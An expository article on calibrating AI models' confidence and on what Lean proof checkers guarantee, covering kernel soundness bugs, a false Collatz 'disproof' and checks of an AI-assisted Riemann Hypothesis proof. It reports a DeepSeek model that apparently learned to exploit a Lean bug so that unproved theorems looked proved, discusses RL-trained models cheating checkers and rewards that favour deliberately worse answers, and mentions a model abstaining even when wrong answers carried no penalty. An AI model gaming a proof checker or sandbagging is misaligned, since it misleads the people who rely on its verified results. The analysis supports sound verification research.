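A model that has thought for longer has more evidence about whether its answer is right, but this helps calibration only if its confidence responds to that evidence. Mei and colleagues tested this with models from late 2024 and early 2025, which often claimed more than 85% confidence even when wrong. They raised the reasoning effort of two models from low to high. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. These results are consistent with the simple explanation that a model that is always confident becomes better calibrated when it gets more answers right. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Lacombe and colleagues in which larger reasoning budgets also made models more overconfident.

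*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a way that longer reasoning could make a model overconfident. If a model settles on an answer at the start and never abandons it, every later token depends on that choice, so the text is likely to fill up with points in its favor. If the model's confidence depends on how consistent the text looks, it will rise as the reasoning gets longer, although the chance that the answer is right stays the same. The argument doesn't apply when a model finds its mistake and changes its answer, as reasoning models sometimes do.

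More recent models still have the problem on some tasks. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved problems. Confidence given afterward was often better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But on logic problems, which are more like proofs than trivia questions are, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse on both measures after solving. Its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472, and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695.

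Expressions of doubt in the reasoning aren't a reliable guide either. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analyzed 15,282 reasoning traces from 15 models. Training models to think for longer made them acknowledge uncertainty more often, but these acknowledgements were either unrelated to whether the answer was right or more common with wrong answers.

Mei and colleagues also had a fresh instance read the first one's reasoning and give its own confidence in the answer. In one example, the question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The first instance answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year was 1969. The second found that the reasoning relied on guesses about Serra's early career, and lowered the confidence to 20%. This review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Asking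 for flaws in the reasoning worked better than asking neutrally about uncertainty.

### Rescaling scores on held-out data

If a model's 90% usually means 30%, a user can simply read it as 30%. To learn the right correction, researchers collect forecasts with known outcomes, fit a formula to them, and apply it to new forecasts. They call the cases used for fitting "held-out" because they keep them separate from both the model's training data and the final test. A common formula works on the logarithm of the odds:

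$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = a\,\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b$$

Here $c$ is the model's original confidence and $\hat c$ is the corrected one. Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling, which for a yes-or-no outcome is the special case with $b = 0$ and $a = 1/T$. A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score toward 50%.

Correcting the forecasts for the open conjectures requires the shift $b$ as well as temperature scaling. All of the forecasts were at least 50%, and changing $T$ alone cannot move a forecast from above 50% to below it. Fitting the formula to the five bands gives $a \approx 1.5$ and $b \approx -3.1$, which turns a forecast of 52.5% into about 5% and one of 82.5% into about 30%.

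If $a$ is positive, the corrected scores rank proofs in the same order as the originals, so rescaling makes Model C from the first section nearly perfect but can't help Model B. The conjecture forecasts are somewhere in between. Even replacing every forecast with the success rate of its band would give a Brier score of about 0.083, only slightly better than the 0.093 from giving every problem the same 9/87 chance. This comparison also favors the corrected forecasts, because the same outcomes are used to correct and score them.

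### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can also train a model to report more accurate probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to earn more. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training does nothing to encourage accurate confidence reports, and a wild guess earns more on average than answering "I don't know".

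A proper scoring rule is a reward that is highest on average when the reported probability is the true one. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani and colleagues, 2025) built such a rule into training. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model reports confidence $p$, the reward is:

$$r = y - \lambda\,(y-p)^2$$

The first term rewards correctness. The second is the Brier penalty, with a weight $\lambda$ that the developer chooses. Take $\lambda = 1$, so that a right answer earns $1-(1-p)^2 = 2p - p^2$ and a wrong one earns $-p^2$. If the answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is:

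$$q(2p - p^2) + (1-q)(-p^2) = 2pq - p^2 = q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when $p = q$ and lowers the reward otherwise, so honest reporting maximizes the expected reward. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.27 if it reports 90%. The reward also favors finding better answers, because $q^2$ grows with $q$.

A large $\lambda$ can undermine that second incentive. With $\lambda = 2$, an honest model's expected reward is $q - 2q(1-q)$, which is negative whenever $q$ is below 50%. It would score higher by writing an obviously wrong proof and reporting 0% confidence, which gives a reward of zero. When $\lambda$ is at most 1, deliberately giving a worse answer never increases the expected reward.

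*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model with the $\lambda = 1$ reward and found that when the model was wrong, it was now uncertain instead of confident. But when Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Damani and colleagues' method, its average ECE on five sets of math problems was 0.189, worse than the 0.130 of a model they rewarded only for right answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they measured the first model's confidence by its stated percentages and the second's with a probe. Still, it shows that giving a reward the right optimum doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. When Wang and colleagues varied $\lambda$, they traded accuracy for calibration and never consistently improved both.

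*CALIBER* (2026) trains the confidence a model states before and after it reasons. After training, reasoning raised the model's confidence more on questions it went on to answer correctly than on those it got wrong, so the model was using its reasoning as evidence.

### Rewarding a gap in confidence

Wang and colleagues proposed another method, Reinforcement Learning with Confidence Margin (RLCM), which measures confidence throughout the reasoning, not just at the end. They stop the model at several points $b$ and make it answer immediately, several times at each point. The share of correct answers, $Y_b$, shows how promising the reasoning was at that point. A probe computes a confidence score, $C_b$, from the model's activations at the same point.

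They then split the points into a good set $\mathcal{B}^+$, where at least half of the forced answers were right, and a bad set $\mathcal{B}^-$. The model's reward is:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^+|}\sum_{b\in \mathcal{B}^+} C_b - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}^-|}\sum_{b\in \mathcal{B}^-} C_b\right)$$

$R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 if the final answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The bracket is the margin, which is the average confidence at the good points minus the average at the bad ones. If the probe gives 0.8 and 0.7 at two good points and 0.4 at a bad one, the margin is 0.35. The probe learns separately to predict $Y_b$, while the reward encourages the model to reason in a way that makes good and bad points easy to tell apart.

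RLCM's average ECE on the five sets of math problems was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for the model rewarded only for right answers, and their accuracy was almost the same (61.8% and 62.1%). The original model had an ECE of 0.101 before any of this training, so most of RLCM's benefit came from avoiding the damage that rewarding only right answers did to calibration. When every version used a probe, rewarding confidence during the reasoning worked better than rewarding it only at the end. On the 2025 AIME, ECE was 0.317 with a Brier penalty on the final confidence, 0.171 with a Brier penalty throughout, and 0.123 with RLCM.

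This training requires answers that a program can compare with a known solution. To use it on written proofs, a developer would have to stop each proof at several points, have the model finish it several times from each point, and grade all the results. That would be expensive, and the grades would be only as reliable as the verifier.

### Training a model to abstain

Sometimes the best response is "I don't know". Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a model to answer only when its confidence was above a threshold $t$ chosen by the user. A right answer scored 1, abstaining scored 0, and a wrong answer scored $-t/(1-t)$. At a threshold of 90%, one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones.

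If the model has a probability $q$ of being right, answering earns an average of:

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive exactly when $q$ is greater than $t$, so an ideal model would follow the user's threshold. But the small, 4-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained abstained about as often at every threshold, and it sometimes refused to answer even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

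They got better results by having the model report a probability $p$ and letting a simple rule withhold any answer with $p$ below $t$. To train this, they rescaled the rewards so that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1, and abstaining $2t - 1$, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A right answer with confidence $p$ goes through at every threshold below $p$, so its average reward is:

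$$\int_0^p 1\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2p - p^2$$

The same calculation for a wrong answer gives $-p^2$. These are the rewards from the Brier rule with $\lambda = 1$, so learning when to abstain at every possible threshold is the same task as learning to report honest probabilities.

On a hard set of contest problems, withholding doubtful answers improved the small trained model's ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. These figures compare each model with its own starting point, so they don't mean that the small model solved more problems. Although it was trained only on math, its calibration error on SimpleQA was similar to those of Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it answered far fewer questions correctly. As with Claude Opus 4.8's proofs, low calibration error combined with low accuracy may mostly reflect that a model has learned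 to state low confidence.

### Acceptance thresholds with a guarantee

A journal that used an AI system to screen proofs might want a promise that at most 5% of the accepted ones are wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a method for multiple-choice questions that would work in much the same way. After rescaling the confidence scores, the system accepts answers at or above a threshold $\tau$ and passes the rest to a person. Two quantities describe the result on $N$ test cases:

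$$\text{Coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number accepted}}{N}, \qquad \text{Risk}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number accepted and wrong}}{\text{number accepted}}$$

Raising the threshold lowers the coverage and, if the scores discriminate well, also lowers the risk. Picking the threshold with the lowest observed risk isn't safe, because that risk may be low only by chance. Conformal methods allow for this by using the test cases to derive a guarantee about future ones. In one version, Learn Then Test, the researcher chooses a maximum risk $\alpha$ and a failure probability $\delta$, then tests the hypothesis that the true risk is above $\alpha$ at each threshold. The system uses only thresholds for which the data reject that hypothesis, after a correction for testing many thresholds. The true risk is then at most $\alpha$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

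The guarantee doesn't require the model to be calibrated. If its scores are poor, the method sets a stricter threshold and accepts fewer answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests on contest problems, the method controlled the risk for every model they tried. But the model trained to state percentages gave such coarse numbers that only a few distinct levels of risk were possible, and the one trained only on right answers was more cautious than necessary.

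A researcher who chooses a single threshold in advance needs at least 59 accepted test proofs, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted proofs are wrong. Lowering that limit to 1% raises the minimum to 299. If any of the test proofs are wrong, she needs more.

The guarantee also requires the test cases and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the cases would have been equally likely. This holds if they are all random draws from the same pool. It fails if the journal tested the system on last year's submissions and authors have since started using a new model. It also fails if authors keep revising their proofs until the system accepts them. Even when the cases are exchangeable, the 5% is an average over accepted proofs, and the rate could be much higher among the longest ones.

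### New problems, rare successes and unknown outcomes

A correction that works on one kind of problem can make calibration worse on another. The formula fitted to the conjecture forecasts turns 82.5% into about 30%, which would be far too low for textbook exercises. Calibration training can also fail to carry over to other kinds of problem. Wang and colleagues' version of the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.111 on one set of contest problems but 0.517 on the science questions in GPQA, where it was right only 17% of the time. RLCM did much better on GPQA, with an ECE of 0.044. That is good evidence that its probe works beyond math, but the answers were short and easy to mark, unlike a research proof.

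Another problem is that the Brier reward gives a model almost no incentive to distinguish hopeless proofs from those with a small chance of being right. If a proof has a 2% chance of being right, reporting 0% lowers the expected reward by only 0.0004. Wu and colleagues also derived a logarithmic reward, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, so errors in small probabilities matter more.

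Rescaling is less reliable because there are so few successes to learn from. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it rated between 0.80 and 0.89, which is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 69%. A conformal threshold might accept nothing. The model solved two of the five conjectures (40%) it rated at 0.85 or higher, and no lower threshold gives a higher success rate, so those forecasts could not support a useful guarantee.

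Calibration is hardest for claims whose truth nobody ever learns, because rescaling, scoring rules, probes and conformal thresholds all need examples with known outcomes. Developers might use a verifier's verdicts instead, but the model would then learn to predict the verdicts. In the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 20% of wrong proofs, only 10% of the proofs were correct but 27.5% passed. A model that can't tell its good proofs from its bad ones would score best by reporting 27.5% for every proof. It would look perfectly calibrated against the verdicts while overstating its chance of being right by almost a factor of three.

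Formal proofs can supply some of the missing outcomes, as they did for the nine solved conjectures. But when an attempt to formalize a written proof fails, the proof may be wrong, or it may be correct but hard to formalize. If a developer leaves out these unresolved cases, the record will contain many confirmed successes and few confirmed failures. An overconfident model could then look well calibrated because most of its mistakes were never counted.

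## What a formal proof checker guarantees

A record of successes and failures in formal proofs is only as reliable as the program that checks the proofs. In Lean, that program is the kernel. Most of the software that processes an author's text before it reaches the kernel can contain mistakes without causing the kernel to accept a false theorem.

### From source text to the kernel

Here is a very small theorem in Lean. If p and q are both true, then q and p are both true.

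```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line states the theorem, and `h` is a name for the assumption that p and q both hold. The other lines are instructions, called tactics in Lean. The first tactic splits the goal into two smaller goals, q and p, and the next two prove them from `h`.

Lean then elaborates the text, which means translating it into a much more basic language that leaves nothing implicit. During this stage it runs the tactics, and they build a proof term:

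```lean
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

In Lean's logic every statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so checking a proof means checking types. The kernel starts with `h`, which proves "p and q". `And.right` turns any proof of "p and q" into a proof of q, and `And.left` turns it into a proof of p. `And.intro` combines proofs of two statements into a proof of both, in the order given. The whole term therefore proves "q and p", which matches the theorem's statement, so the kernel accepts it. If the tactics had put the two parts in the wrong order, the term would have proved "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it.

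Sometimes two types match only after a calculation. A proof of 4 = 4 also works as a proof of 2 + 2 = 4, because the kernel can compute that 2 + 2 is 4. Deciding whether two expressions are equal in this sense is one of the more complicated things a kernel does.

Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms. A language model, like a tactic, can produce thousands of bad terms without doing harm if the kernel rejects them all. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* compares the kernel to an auditor who can check whether a business's accounts add up without understanding the business.

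When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions in use, as long as the kernel and everything it runs on worked correctly. Acceptance doesn't show that the statement is the conjecture the mathematician cares about, or that a written proof published alongside the code is correct.

### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a checked proof to mean what it claims.

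| Part of the base | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | The rules could allow a contradiction |
| Kernel | The program could skip a check that the rules require |
| Runtime | Faulty memory management or arithmetic could corrupt the kernel's work |
| Libraries | A definition might not mean what its name suggests |
| Hardware | A computer error could turn a rejection into an acceptance |

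If a proof checker accepted a contradiction, it could no longer guarantee anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. In Lean, this would happen if someone could prove `False`, a statement that should have no proof. A fault that makes such a proof possible is a soundness fault.

Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, uses three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof choose an object from any nonempty collection. The third makes equivalent objects equal once a proof has grouped them into classes. Most mathematicians already accept principles like these, so the axioms are probably the safest part of the trusted base.

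The guarantee also depends, less obviously, on the checker's runtime. Lean uses an outside library, GMP, for arithmetic with very large numbers. Since version 4.34.0, Lean has required a recent release of GMP because bugs in earlier releases could make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

The kernel also checks the proofs in Mathlib, so the mathematician doesn't have to trust the people who wrote them, but she does have to trust the definitions that appear in her theorem. She can mostly rule out a random hardware error by repeating the check on another computer.

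Someone who only opens a Lean file and looks for error messages relies on far more than this. Lean is also a general-purpose programming language, and a file can run code while Lean compiles it. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warns that malicious code anywhere in the project or in Lean itself can spoil the verification. Even a fault far from the kernel can mislead a reader. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in how Lean cuts up strings of text, which made Lean 4.33.1 display blue checkmarks beside a tiny, meaningless "proof" of the theorem.

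For a proof from an untrusted source, it is safer to export the finished proof terms to a plain data file. A separate program can then check the file without running any of the author's code.

### Placeholders, extra axioms and substitute statements

A Lean file can compile without proving its main theorem. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning so that people can write long proofs in pieces. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a `sorry` in one lemma lets Lean accept everything built on that lemma.

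An author can also declare a statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, to be an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on and shows any `sorry`.

Extra axioms can be legitimate if the author discloses them. On November 29, 2026, Axiom Math announced an extension of the recent Riemann Hypothesis proof to a wider family of functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an independent check confirmed that the code compiles and uses exactly three extra axioms, which Axiom Math had declared. These axioms stand for theorems from the literature, and someone still has to confirm that they state those theorems correctly.

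A checker can also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, which is harder to notice. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) describes a file that redefines the plus sign as multiplication and then proves that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because 1 × 0 is 0. Lean's usual tools reported no problem and still displayed the theorem as "1 + 0 = 0".

The remedy is for someone other than the proof's author to write a reference statement that uses only trusted definitions, with a `sorry` in place of the proof. A program then checks that the submitted theorem has exactly the same statement once all notation is expanded, that it uses only permitted axioms, and that a kernel accepts its proof. Rute asked for an official tool to do this in May 2025, when two unofficial ones already existed. Lean's developers now recommend a tool called Comparator for proofs that might be dishonest.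 A person still has to judge whether the reference statement is the right one.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

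The kernel had failed to check one part of a complicated kind of definition. An error in that part could lead to a proof of `False`, from which any statement follows, including that the Collatz conjecture is wrong. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the fault because the elaborator checks that part, so the proof had to bypass the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel.

skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account of what happened next. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

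Exporting the proof gave no protection, because the export included the bad definition. Lean (2026) warned users that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator. Nanoda, a second kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language, should have caught the fault because it checked the part that Lean's kernel missed. But the disproof also passed a version of nanoda from a week earlier, which had an unrelated gap that made it wrongly accept the expression Lean's kernel never inspected.

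Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's gap. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, suggested that both faults were discovered at about the same time because AI models had become good enough to find them.

lean4lean, another checker, had the same fault as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was a port of the official code. A mathematician who ran Lean's kernel and lean4lean would have had two acceptances but little more evidence than one.

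### Other faults found with AI help

The Collatz case was one of several in 2026. Six days before the fix, Lean (2026) had released a repair for a fault that Patrick Hulin found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Lean (2026) fixed three more faults that allowed a proof of `False`. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

| Fixed in | Fault | Would another checker have helped? |
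|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (July 22) | The kernel accepted a stray variable in a stored value | Yes, and Comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2 (July 28) | The kernel skipped part of a definition (the Collatz case) | An up-to-date nanoda rejected the proof, but lean4lean had the same fault |
| 4.34.0 (September 14) | The kernel's answer to one question could depend on which questions came before it | Yes, nanoda caught the known exploits |
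| 4.34.0 | The kernel treated an unclear case as a "no" and skipped a safeguard | nanoda also accepted the false proof, but the developers believe lean4lean was unaffected |
| 4.34.0 | A counter in the runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Yes, if the checker didn't use Lean's runtime |

Faults like these affect different users. Lean's release notes distinguish faults that require malicious code to run alongside the kernel from faults that persist after export. Using an exported file is enough to protect against the first kind. The user also needs a checker without the same fault to protect against the second.

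Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that there was a short spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel, its other checkers and other proof assistants. Before then, he says, Lean had gone many years with very few soundness faults.

The usual reason for using several kernels is that a bug in one is unlikely to be in another (Hindustan Times). The table mostly supports this, but two of the five faults came with a false proof that at least one version of nanoda also accepted. People and models deliberately searched for these faults, so we can't use the table to estimate how often two checkers would fail together on an ordinary proof.

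### Why honest use is a weak test

Mathlib contains more than 270,000 theorems, according to slides from Lean. If none of their proofs depends on a kernel fault, and we treat them as a random sample of honest proofs, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 90,000 such proofs depend on one. But that limit applies only to proofs by people who were trying to prove true theorems, so we can infer much less from it about a system that tries anything that might pass.

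For example, suppose a random attempt at a proof has a one in a billion chance of triggering an obscure fault. The chance that any of 270,000 proofs written in good faith would trigger it is about 1 in 3,700, so decades of ordinary use might never reveal it. A system that made ten billion attempts would trigger it about ten times. If the system were working on a false conjecture, every proof that passed would exploit the fault, since a false conjecture has no valid proof. A system that can read the kernel's source code may need far fewer attempts.

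This can happen without an AI system intending to cheat, because training rewards whatever the checker accepts, just as it does with a verifier of written proofs. Rute's proposal followed an incident with a DeepSeek model that wrote Lean proofs. During training, the model had apparently learned to use a bug that made a theorem look proved even though Lean had never added it to its list of checked results. A standard rechecking tool wouldn't have helped, because it didn't test whether the theorem was on that list.

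That bug was outside the kernel. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. This is somewhat reassuring about current agents, but he would not know about a successful exploit that nobody noticed.

Two specialists in formal verification have bet $256, payable to a charity of the winner's choice, on whether a false AI-generated proof will fool experts for at least 48 hours. The one who bet that it will wins if someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator within a year of the bet's announcement. At least two experienced Lean programmers must examine the proof and discuss it on Zulip, the Lean community's chat site, and it must take at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that its statement is subtly wrong or that it exploits a subtle bug in Lean.

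The specialist who expects this to happen argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces models that cheat, and that companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs. The other, who reviews Lean code for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more soundness faults and more cheating, but thinks the community would catch a false proof in time. A proof that exploited the kernel would have to fit into an export file that can't run code. Experts could safely examine that file with many tools, and a growing variety of kernels would make it harder for a false proof to pass them all. The reviewer is more worried about a small trick hidden in an enormous proof.

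These defenses would make an attack harder, but the Collatz disproof was exported and still passed a second kernel, which was one week out of date. The outcome of the bet also won't show how often false proofs pass. A false proof would count against the prediction whether experts exposed it after 47 hours or nobody ever found its flaw.

### Checking the Riemann Hypothesis proof

Levent Alpöge used an internal version of Claude to produce a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which he released on November 20, 2026. He admitted that he had not yet mastered all the mathematics. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof "verified in Lean": whether the statement is correct, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that exact statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean.

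The Riemann Hypothesis is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained this statement, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have written it to suit their proof. Volunteers put the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

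Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) includes a log of his checks at MIT. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives some further details of these runs.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Compare 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical |
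| Recheck every file with Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| Check the full export with nanoda | Accepted in about 28 minutes |
| Check the full export with con-leche | Accepted in about 3 minutes |
| Check every file with lean4lean | Accepted, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computation |

Comparing the Mathlib files matters because an altered definition could have changed what the theorem meant. The five main theorems include a version of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

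On November 21 the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared "full confidence" that the proof of the classical hypothesis was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file, and several kernels had accepted it, including two new ones, con-leche and con-ron. These two come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem as long as set theory is consistent, as IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reports.

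Some of the individual checks were weaker than they look. Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which is older than the version that fixed the three faults from September, so its kernel had known soundness faults unless the developers had also added those fixes to 4.33.1. Acceptance by that kernel alone would therefore have been poor evidence about a proof from a powerful AI system. The newly verified checkers add a good deal to the case because nanoda had previously shared one of the September faults. Sutherland also ran his checks with Claude Code, another product built on Claude, but this is unlikely to have affected the outcome because dozens of other people got matching results.

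Sutherland hadn't finished all his own checks when the communities made their announcement. On the evening of November 20 he listed two as still in progress, a run of Comparator and a recheck of the full export with Lean's official kernel. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that the kernel recheck and an end-to-end check were still running on November 22. The joint statement lists Comparator and the official kernel among the programs that had confirmed the proof, so other people may have finished these runs first. Sutherland had already rechecked every file separately with the same kernel, and con-leche had confirmed that all five theorems matched their reference statements.

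The proof could be wrong only if all of these checkers accepted the same invalid export, or if Mathlib's statement differed from the real hypothesis. On the day of the release, before the community had finished its checks, the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. He added that one has to be careful about whether a Lean proof proves the intended statement, according to an account quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* The comparison with Mathlib's statement removed much of that doubt. Xataka reports that Sutherland later put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

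On November 25, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues, again working with Claude, published a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines that proves the same five theorems and has passed independent checks. A trick hidden in the original 17 million lines might not have survived such a drastic rewrite, and would be easier to find if it had. Root.cz reported in early December that people had raised minor technical points but no documented error that would refute the proof.

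Mathematicians have been less enthusiastic about how the result came about. Maynard was "super excited" but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has explained the main argument in 15 steps, and others have published written versions of 1,155 and 1,687 pages. AI systems did much of the work on both, and no independent person has reviewed either in full.

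The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, still listed it as unsolved on November 22. A solution must first appear in a qualifying publication, after which at least two years must pass and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Martin Bridson, the institute's president, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The listing reflects these rules and isn't evidence of a flaw in the proof.

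### Does computer proof make mathematics empirical?

A mathematician who accepts the Riemann proof today does so mostly because she trusts some programs and the people who ran them. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that such trust makes mathematics partly empirical, dependent on observation as well as reasoning. His example was the four color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 by having a computer check a long list of cases.

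Tymoczko said that a proof normally convinces mathematicians, can be put in a formal language, and is short and clear enough for a person to survey, meaning to read through and confirm. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four color proof. Mathematicians believed its steps were correct because they believed, based on experience, that the computer and its program had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who counts the theorem as proved has to allow something like an experiment into mathematics.

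Tymoczko imagined a community with a brilliant mathematician named Simon, whose record is so good that people start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Their trust might be reasonable, but they would be relying on Simon's authority instead of an argument. Tymoczko saw an appeal to a computer as similar in form, though we have better evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, computers give mathematicians a new way to check proofs without changing what a proof is. This is a good answer to the claim that the concept of proof has changed, but it doesn't refute Tymoczko's point about the grounds for belief, because mathematicians still need evidence that the computer checked the proof correctly.

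Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that those grounds were never purely logical. Traditional proofs often include long calculations, which readers trust partly because they know from experience that careful people usually calculate correctly. Hume made a similar point about human fallibility. If they are right, Tymoczko's conclusion also holds for pencil-and-paper proofs, and computers change only how much of a proof depends on this kind of trust.

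Tyler Burge argued that mathematical knowledge gained through a computer can still be independent of experience. Someone following a long proof relies on memory for the earlier steps, but "my memory is reliable" isn't one of the proof's premises. Burge thought a person could rely on a computer in a similar way. His argument is strongest when there is no particular reason for doubt. After the Collatz case, a careful mathematician would want to know which version of which checker accepted a proof, and she can learn that only from experience.

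Formal proofs have made this dependence easier to test than it was in 1979. Twelve referees said they were "99% sure" of Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture but couldn't certify it. Hales then organized a formal proof, which took from 2003 to 2014. Someone who doubts a formal proof can rerun the check, use a checker that someone else wrote, or inspect a single step, which is more than they could do if they doubted a referee's judgment.

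None of this explains to the mathematician why the theorem is true. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that convincing people of a result used to mean explaining it, because only someone who followed the reasoning could check it. If mathematicians come to understand the argument Rubinstein has outlined, they will have reasons to believe the Riemann Hypothesis that don't depend on Lean.

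## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

The volunteers who checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof could compare its theorem with a statement already in Mathlib. Most research claims have no such statement, so someone has to write one, and an AI system now often writes both the statement and the proof. Autoformalization means having an AI system translate ordinary mathematics into a formal language. A translation is faithful if it has the same mathematical content as the original.

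If the mathematician gives the forty-page proof to such a system and gets back Lean code that compiles, she still has to check whether the Lean theorem states her conjecture and whether the Lean proof follows her original argument. If the theorem states something else, even a valid proof of it may have no bearing on her conjecture. If the theorem does state her conjecture but the Lean proof takes a different route, the conjecture is true, but nobody has checked her original argument.

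The theorem doesn't have to match the conjecture exactly, because a proof of a stronger claim also proves the conjecture. But a counterexample to the stronger claim may leave the conjecture open.

### How a statement can go wrong

An impossible hypothesis makes a theorem empty:

```lean
theorem anything (n : Nat) (h : n < 0) : n = n + 1 :=
  absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)
```

No natural number is less than zero, so this theorem never applies, and Lean would accept any other conclusion in place of n = n + 1. In a real file, the contradiction could be spread over a dozen technical assumptions that each look reasonable.

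Mathlib lacks much of the geometry needed for the Lean proofs in the study of 100 conjectures, so Khaitan and colleagues added missing facts to several theorems as named hypotheses. Lean then proves only that the conclusion holds if those facts do. If one of them is false, the theorem could be vacuous and establish nothing about the conclusion.

Changing the order of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is" can make a claim trivially true. A function f has an upper bound if there is a number C such that f(n) ≤ C for every n. If someone formalizes this in Lean as "for every n there is a C such that f(n) ≤ C", the statement is true of every function, because C can be f(n) itself.

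A formal conclusion can also be weaker than the paper's claim. A paper might claim that an equation has exactly one solution when its Lean theorem states only that there is at most one, which would be true even if there were none.

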